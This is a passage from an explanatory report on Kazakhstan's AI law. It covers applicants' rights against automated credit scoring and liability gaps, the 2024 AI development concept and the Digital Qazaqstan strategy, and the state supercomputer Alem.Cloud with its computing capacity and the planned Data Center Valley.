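The bank is probably the system's possessor, so it chooses the system's risk level. It can defend a medium rating because an outage would slow lending without causing an emergency. With that rating, the bank avoids the fine for mismanaged risks, even if the model discriminates. The supplier may share the bank's duties if it still owns the system, but the ministry would find it hard to enforce them abroad.

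The applicant's rights depend largely on whether he or she is a "user". An applicant who enters their details in the bank's app and gets an instant answer has a reasonable claim to be one, but the claim is much weaker for someone who hands a paper form to a clerk, because the clerk uses the system. Article 7(2) favours a broad reading, since it gives rights to users about whom the system makes decisions, and a scoring system's decisions are usually about applicants, not clerks. The drafting history favours a narrower reading, because the Mazhilis, deliberately or carelessly, replaced "every individual" with "user".

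The ministry has described the right without this limit. According to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Adopts Central Asia's First AI Law*, the ministry said that "citizens" should learn when AI influences a decision and may request explanations. A court would have to apply the statute, but the ministry's statement may help an applicant argue for the broad reading.

| Step | Applicant is a user | Not a user; no employee took part | Not a user; an employee took part |
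|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | That the service involves AI, and how the processing works | How the processing works and what may follow | At most, the consumer notice about risks |
| Explanation | Of results that affect the applicant, as the user agreement and legislation provide | The main factors, where other legislation provides for this | No specific right |
| Objection | Information on how to object | An answer in three working days, then an appeal | No specific right |
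| Compensation | Under the Civil Code | Under the Civil Code | Under the Civil Code |

A user also has the rights in the middle column if no employee took part. Those rights come from the personal data law and from the Digital Code, which took effect on 12 July 2026, according to Moore's *Digital Code of the Republic of Kazakhstan* (2026). An official summary, *President Signs the Digital Code of Kazakhstan*, mentions the code's right to a specialist's review but omits the condition that other legislation must provide for one. The applicant has to work out their rights from three statutes, and GRATA International's *Digital Compliance 2026* finds "systemic inconsistencies" in the new framework.

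Even an applicant in the middle column may have little recourse. The bank can include consent to automated processing in its application form, and that consent lifts the prohibition in Article 19-1. The bank can also argue that a refusal changes no rights because nobody has a right to a loan, although the applicant could reply that the article also protects legitimate interests. The bank must consider an objection within three working days, but Article 19-1 does not require a person to reassess the application, so the bank could meet the deadline by confirming the refusal.

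An applicant who applied on paper and whose score was approved by a clerk has the fewest legal means of challenging it. Article 6 of the AI law still prohibits discrimination, but the applicant would have to suspect it without having a specific right to learn how the score was produced.

Article 24 leaves compensation to the Civil Code, which has no special rules on harm from autonomous AI. Khamidullina and Greshnikov expect courts to apply general tort law, under which a claimant must prove an unlawful act, fault and a direct causal link. They consider it "virtually impossible" to prove the fault of a particular programmer or owner when the harm results from multi-layered machine learning.

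A loan applicant has better prospects than this suggests. The same lawyers suggest that an owner could be at fault for failing to check a system for bias against its own clients, for refusing human oversight, or for using a consumer chatbot to score borrowers. An applicant could prove such failures without explaining how the model works internally. The lawyers also warn that a company without proper records would struggle to show that it took reasonable precautions. Causation and loss may be harder to prove, because the applicant must show that a fair assessment would have led to a loan and that the refusal cost money. If the bank has to pay, whether it can recover anything will depend largely on its contract with the supplier. The AI law does not require either company to carry insurance.

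### The Aequitas criticisms and the case for a framework law

Khamidullina and Greshnikov criticise the difficulty of proving fault and the lack of definitions for developers, distributors and integrators. For example, a Kazakh company may own a chatbot that a local firm built on a model from OpenAI. If the chatbot causes harm, the law does not make clear which of the three is responsible for what. Article 8(2) makes everyone who creates or operates a system, including developers, responsible according to their role. The two lawyers would also hold developers strictly liable for defects in a system's architecture, so that victims would not have to prove fault.

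They also consider the fines insignificant for medium-sized and large businesses. Banks, telecoms operators and digital platforms may worry more about damage to their reputations, but that damage depends on the public learning of violations.

The usual reply to such complaints is that a framework law sets out principles and leaves the detail to later rules. Smyshlyaeva made a version of this argument when answering senators about autonomous systems. Rustembekova and Zhagalov (2026), in *The current state of legal regulation of artificial intelligence*, similarly call the legal regime transitional. The statute of 24 June 2026 gives the argument some support, because its full title, which Baker McKenzie quotes, includes road traffic and "advanced technologies in transport", a field in which Smyshlyaeva had expected a separate law.

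In October 2026, state bodies, employers and trade unions signed a declaration on AI in industry at a forum in Astana. The headline of Slegina (2026), *В Казахстане утвердили правила применения ИИ на производстве*, describes it as approved rules. The signatories agreed that people should make the final decisions affecting workers, and that retraining should come ahead of technological change. Unions can cite the declaration in negotiations, but it is not a ministerial order, and Slegina mentions no penalties or inspections. It gives no new claim to a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring model.

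The healthcare bill, which passed its first reading in the Kurultai on 25 November 2026, is a better example of later legislation adding detail. According to Ak Zhaiyk's *Правила работы с ИИ в больницах и поликлиниках предложили в Казахстане* (2026), it would set common safety standards for medical AI and allow such systems only as auxiliary tools, with the treating doctor alone making diagnoses and prescribing treatment. This would limit AI to what the AI law classes as low autonomy in those decisions, a restriction the AI law itself does not attach to that category. Medical staff would also be personally responsible for the accuracy of the data they enter.

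The bill would make it clearer who is responsible for a diagnosis, but it may leave doctors answering for other people's mistakes. If an imaging model misses a tumour because its developer trained it on poor data, the doctor who relied on it is the obvious person to blame. The provisions that Ak Zhaiyk lists do not address the developer's liability, so the patient would probably still depend on general tort law. The bill could change before it becomes law.

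Sector rules can settle what AI may do in a clinic or a car, but the Aequitas criticisms apply across the economy. To address them, parliament would have to amend the AI law's definitions, the Civil Code's rules on fault and the fines in the Code of Administrative Offences. The Republic of Kazakhstan's published notes to the AI law list no new definition of a developer among the June 2026 amendments. On 4 December, Smyshlyaeva presented eight further steps for adapting legislation to new technologies. Brynyuk (2026), in *«ИИ-Курултай» против бюрократии*, highlights three of these steps: an end to duplicate paperwork, a legal status for pilot projects and machine-readable legislation.

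## The state supercomputer, the AI platform and the development concept

Kazakhstan's AI law also makes the state a supplier of data and computing power. These provisions continue a policy the government adopted in 2024, before it had an AI bill or much hardware.

### The development concept

The cabinet approved the AI development concept on 16 July 2024, according to Interfax's *Kazakh govt adopts AI Development Concept until 2029* (2024), and Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov signed it as Resolution No. 592 eight days later. The resolution, published in Japanese translation as the Government of Kazakhstan's *2024～2029年の人工知能（AI）開発コンセプト* (2024), covers data, infrastructure, skills, research, regulation and a programme to speed up AI projects. The government wants Kazakhstan to sell AI products on the world market as well as use foreign technology.

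The government considered the shortage of computing power the biggest obstacle. Five universities and institutes had supercomputers with a combined speed of about 72 teraflops, or 72 trillion calculations a second. If that figure measures the high-precision arithmetic usual in science, one of the Nvidia H200 chips Kazakhstan bought in 2025 is nearly as fast as all five machines together. Al-Farabi Kazakh National University had ordered a much larger machine, but start-ups often had to rent computing power abroad.

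The concept's principle on regulation was that technology should come first and rules afterwards, but its action plan set a deadline of December 2025 for an AI law. Tokayev signed the law a few weeks before the deadline. The plan also requires the ministry to prepare a yearly programme on the risks of artificial general intelligence with the defence ministry and the National Security Committee.

| Target in the concept | 2025 | 2026 | 2029 |
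|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets collected, running total | 40 | 60 | 120 |
| AI products developed on the national platform | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| Universities and colleges teaching AI | 20% | 30% | 60% |
| Papers in academic journals | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| AI patents | 3 | 5 | 20 |
| Exports of "AI services" | $1 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.8 billion |

Some targets are easy. Kazakh scientists published 191 AI papers in Web of Science journals from 2018 to 2022, or about 38 a year, but the target for 2024 was only 30, though it may cover different journals. The export target almost certainly covers IT services in general, because AI products make up only a tenth of it and the country's total IT exports were worth $547 million in 2023. In June 2026 the Azerbaijani news agency Trend reported that, according to officials, IT-service exports had passed $1 billion. That would meet the 2025 target if the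 figure is for that year.

The ministry must report progress to the government every February, but the public evidence of results is patchy. The first supercomputer started on schedule in July 2025. Kazakhstan has also approved seven national AI standards, on subjects including system architecture and risk management. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan has approved national standards for artificial intelligence* describes this as a step in implementing the concept. It is unclear whether the supercomputer's second phase, due in December 2026, will be on time, or how many of the ten products due on the national platform by then exist.

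### The June 2026 decree

Tokayev signed Decree No. 1311 on 9 June 2026, approving the Digital Qazaqstan strategy, a broader plan to spread digital technology and AI through the economy and government by 2029. The decree gave the government three months to write an action plan and made the heads of state bodies personally responsible for the main targets.

The decree's operative clauses neither repeal nor mention the development concept, so the concept remains in force unless another act has cancelled it. But it has probably lost much of its practical influence, because a presidential decree outranks a government resolution and the ministry, in the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan has adopted the National Strategy "Digital Qazaqstan" until 2029*, calls the strategy the "main guiding document" for technological development.

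The newer targets also overlap with the old ones. Under the concept, half of universities and colleges were to teach AI by 2028. Under the strategy's action plan, at least 80% are to have brought AI into their teaching by then, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Government approves Action Plan to implement Digital Qazaqstan National Strategy through 2029*. The export targets are harder to reconcile. The ministry says the strategy should at least double exports of IT services, but the action plan projects growth of at least 50%, and the concept's target is 80% growth from 2025 to 2029.

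### The platform and its operator

The AI law gives this policy legal force. Under Article 13, state bodies must give the operator of the national AI platform access to their data and compile data libraries, following requirements that the government approves. Security services and other "special state bodies" are exempt. Article 14 allows the operator to store these libraries, develop models and provide AI services.

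The health ministry, for example, might compile a library of hospital records, which a start-up uses to train a diagnostic model once the records are anonymised. Article 27 of Kazakhstan's AI law would let the ministry control how the start-up uses the library for training. The article would also let the ministry, but not the patients, ask how the model works, as far as necessary to check that the start-up had kept to the terms.

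Article 25 describes the platform as a controlled environment for developing, training and trying out models for a limited period. A start-up with a finished product would therefore probably have to run it elsewhere or rent computing power separately.

Article 26 covers the operator's computing resources. The AI ministry writes the access rules and decides which categories of applicant have priority. Access decisions must also take into account a list of priority economic sectors, which the ministry drafts and the government approves.

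The operator is National Information Technologies (NITEC), a joint-stock company under the same ministry. The ministry thus supervises AI systems under the law while its own company runs some of them. NITEC's *Operator of the national artificial intelligence platform* still cites the 2015 informatization law as the basis for the company's services. Article 12 of the AI law leaves the choice of operator to the government, and it is unclear whether the government has made a new appointment under it.

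### Who can use Alem.Cloud

In autumn 2025, before the AI law took effect, a government committee chaired by Bektenov decided to approve rules for allocating capacity on the state supercomputer, Alem.Cloud, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Digital Headquarters*. A formal legal act was to follow. It is unclear whether the ministry has since adopted that act under Article 26.

NITEC opened an application platform in November 2025. Applicants choose the number of chips, the amount of memory and storage, and the rental period, and describe their project. A calculator estimates the cost, and applicants sign with a digital signature. NITEC accepts applications from state agencies, universities, research institutes, start-ups and private companies, and the committee's decision also mentions foreign companies. Applicants must be legal entities. The development concept had promised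 to rent capacity to individual developers too, and NITEC's *National Supercomputer* still describes the machine as "accessible to everyone".

The priority areas include public administration, health, education, farming, oil and gas, mining, energy, transport, construction, robotics, cybersecurity and financial technology. The list covers most of the economy, so it is little help in deciding who goes first when demand exceeds supply. The published descriptions do not rank applicant groups or set quotas for them. In The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan's First Supercomputer*, Oleg Kruglyak, chief operating officer of the IT company AgileSoft.kz, expected large corporations to benefit first and suggested grants of computing time for small start-ups.

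One confirmed use of the Alem.Cloud supercomputer is alem.gpt, an assistant that helps people find and use public services. Its models run on Alem.Cloud, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's account of a visit by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Chips running the assistant are not available at the same time for training new models.

### What Alem.Cloud can do

Alem.Cloud is in a ministry data centre in Astana. Hewlett Packard Enterprise made the servers, Intel the processors and Nvidia the H200 chips that do most of the AI work. Presight, part of the G42 group in the United Arab Emirates, helped design the cluster, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan entered the TOP 100 supercomputers in the world*.

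Official sources differ slightly on the supercomputer's size. The ministry counts 64 servers, which would hold 512 chips at eight per server, but NITEC counts 496 chips, enough for 62 servers. The other two servers may be spares or may manage the rest. The TOP500 supercomputer ranking lists 66,816 cores. If each H200 chip counts as 132 cores and each server's processors add 96, this total exactly matches 58 servers with 464 chips, so the ranking test probably used only part of the machine.

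The ministry told The Astana Times that Alem.Cloud could reach two exaflops, or two quintillion calculations a second. The figure is correct under three favourable assumptions:

- The calculations use FP8, a format that stores each number in only eight bits. This is precise enough for much AI work but not for most scientific simulations.
- The model is "sparse", with half of its values set to zero in a pattern that lets the chip skip them.
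- Every chip runs at its theoretical maximum, which Nvidia gives as 3.958 petaflops (thousand trillion calculations a second). For 496 chips, that makes 1.96 exaflops.

Without sparsity, the maximum falls to 0.98 exaflops. TOP500 measures how fast a computer solves a large set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic. On that test, Alem.Cloud achieved 20.48 petaflops, about a hundredth of the advertised figure, which put it 86th in the world in November 2025. That ranking is a year old, and TOP500 publishes a new list every six months.

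The choice of measure also affects whether the government met its own goal. The concept called for an initial capacity of one exaflop without specifying a precision. Elsewhere, it describes four "supercomputers" totalling 128 petaflops, or 32 each, about what eight of Nvidia's chips reach in FP8 with sparsity. Alem.Cloud reaches almost twice the planned exaflop in FP8 with sparsity, but about 2% of it on the TOP500 measure.

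Neither speed shows directly how large a model Kazakhstan could train. Developers usually train in 16-bit arithmetic, where an H200 has a maximum of 989 teraflops without sparsity. In practice, a well-run cluster might achieve 40% of that. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, all 496 chips would then perform:

496 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable value in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. Alem.Cloud could therefore train a model with 70 billion parameters on about 3.6 trillion tokens. That capacity is ample for the Kazakh-language model the government had in mind in 2024. In the concept, the government planned a first version of KazLLM with seven billion "tokens", presumably meaning parameters. Alem.Cloud could train a model of that size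 on a trillion tokens in about two and a half days.

Alem.Cloud is far too small to train models that could compete with those of the leading developers. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, which it released in 2024. Alem.Cloud would need about six years to perform that many operations, running nothing else. The leading models of late 2026 have probably taken much more computing power. Kruglyak thought Kazakhstan might one day have its own equivalent of ChatGPT, but with this machine it would have to be a smaller model or an adaptation of someone else's.

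### Kazakhtelecom's cluster and the Data Center Valley

Kazakhtelecom, the country's largest telecoms operator, has a second cluster, AI-Farabium, in Almaty. It ranked 103rd on the TOP500 list in November 2025 (EU Reporter, *Kazakhstan joins the world's top 500 most powerful supercomputers*, 2025). It also uses H200 chips, in servers from the American company Supermicro. TOP500 lists its measured speed as 17.93 petaflops, and its core count matches 400 chips, so it is nearly as powerful as the state machine.

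The largest project is the Data Center Valley in Ekibastuz, a coal and power-station city in the north-east. The 2024 concept mentioned a data centre under construction there, due to open in 2025, though this may have been a different project. *Kazakhstan Seeks Digital Leverage in AI Race* (Satubaldina, 2026) reports plans for up to one gigawatt of capacity, with $10 billion from Nvidia and the American company Firebird for a cluster of 100,000 chips. KT-Telecom, a Kazakhtelecom subsidiary, will operate the site.

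| Facility | Size | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alem.Cloud | 496 chips | Running since July 2025 |
| AI-Farabium | About 400 chips | Running since 2025 |
| Data Center Valley, first building | 50 megawatts | Under construction, due to operate from June 2027 |
| Data Center Valley, initial capacity | 125 megawatts | Planned |
| Data Center Valley, full site | Up to 1 gigawatt | Planned, no firm date |

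The 100,000 chips will not all fit in the building due to open in June 2027. Firebird plans more than 70,000 chips and 300 megawatts in Armenia, according to Birbayeva (2026) in *Kazakhstan Emerges as Firebird AI Market With Data Center Valley Project*. At that ratio, 50 megawatts would support about 12,000 chips, and 100,000 chips would need about 430 megawatts. Even 12,000 chips would be more than 20 times as many as Alem.Cloud has, and the planned chips are newer and faster.

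The full gigawatt is more speculative. Birbayeva puts the investment at around $30 billion, three times what Firebird and Nvidia plan to spend. She says Kazakhstan has discussed the project with companies including Microsoft, OpenAI, G42 and the Emirati investor Mubadala.

Kazakh researchers may get little of this capacity. Project estimates put export revenue at $3 billion or more a year, well above the concept's 2029 target for the whole IT sector, which implies that foreign customers would use much of the site. Article 26 covers only the computing resources of the platform's operator, so the ministry cannot use it to give a Kazakh university priority at Ekibastuz or on AI-Farabium. To do that, the ministry would need a contract with the owners or another law.

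### Digital sovereignty

NITEC lists "digital sovereignty" among Alem.Cloud's goals and defines it as independence in processing and storing data within the country. The claim is reasonable in this limited sense, because a hospital or ministry can now run an AI model on sensitive records without sending them to an Amazon or Google server abroad. Kazakhstan also owns the machine, so a foreign cloud company cannot raise prices or cut off access.

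Almost all of the technology is foreign. Besides the American chips and servers, Alem.Cloud uses management software from the European company SUSE, network security from the American company Palo Alto Networks, and encryption and key-management equipment from the French company Thales. NITEC needs foreign suppliers for repairs, updates and replacements, though they do not necessarily have access to the data.

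The Data Center Valley depends on American approval as well. Birbayeva reports that it has an export authorisation from the US Bureau of Industry and Security. If Washington refused further licences, chips already in Kazakhstan would keep working, but the site could not expand as planned or replace them with newer American models. According to the concept, AI hardware quickly becomes obsolete. Alexandre Gomes of the Clingendael Institute, a Dutch think tank, divides AI into four interdependent layers: data, models, computing infrastructure and advanced chips. Kazakhstan has its own data and is building infrastructure and language models, but it buys the chips that the other layers depend on.

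Madiyev, the AI minister, has said that Kazakhstan wants to attract global technology companies and also develop research, start-ups and services at home. In The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's AI Strategy* (2026), he described a plan to process more data and produce more technology domestically, starting with energy and computing. This goal is more realistic than complete independence, which officials do not usually claim. Large data centres might give Kazakhstan some bargaining power with foreign companies that use them, although those companies could take new projects elsewhere.

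Skilled people may be harder to secure than chips. During his October 2026 visit, Huang said that AI development requires energy and people trained in science, mathematics and technology, and that Kazakhstan had significant potential in each, according to Birbayeva's *NVIDIA CEO Proposes Kazakhstan as Global Hub for Physical AI* (2026). His optimism is weak evidence because his company sells the chips.

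Huseyin Atakan Varol, who heads the AI institute at Nazarbayev University, considers Kazakhstan one of the most progressive countries in using AI for financial services, but says that cooperation between industry, universities and government is "not yet fully working". Satubaldina's *Why Kazakhstan's AI Challenge Might Not Be Adoption, but Capability* (2026) adds that the country spends less than 1% of GDP on research and development, nearly all of it public money, and ranks 115th in the world for collaboration between universities and industry. Kazakh banks may therefore find uses for Alem.Cloud sooner than university laboratories.

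Kazakhstan's 2024 AI development concept proposed training up to 25,000 AI specialists in five years, but warned that uncompetitive salaries could drive them abroad. To keep them, it proposed better working conditions and careers in Kazakhstan. Access to Alem.Cloud could improve working conditions but does not raise salaries.
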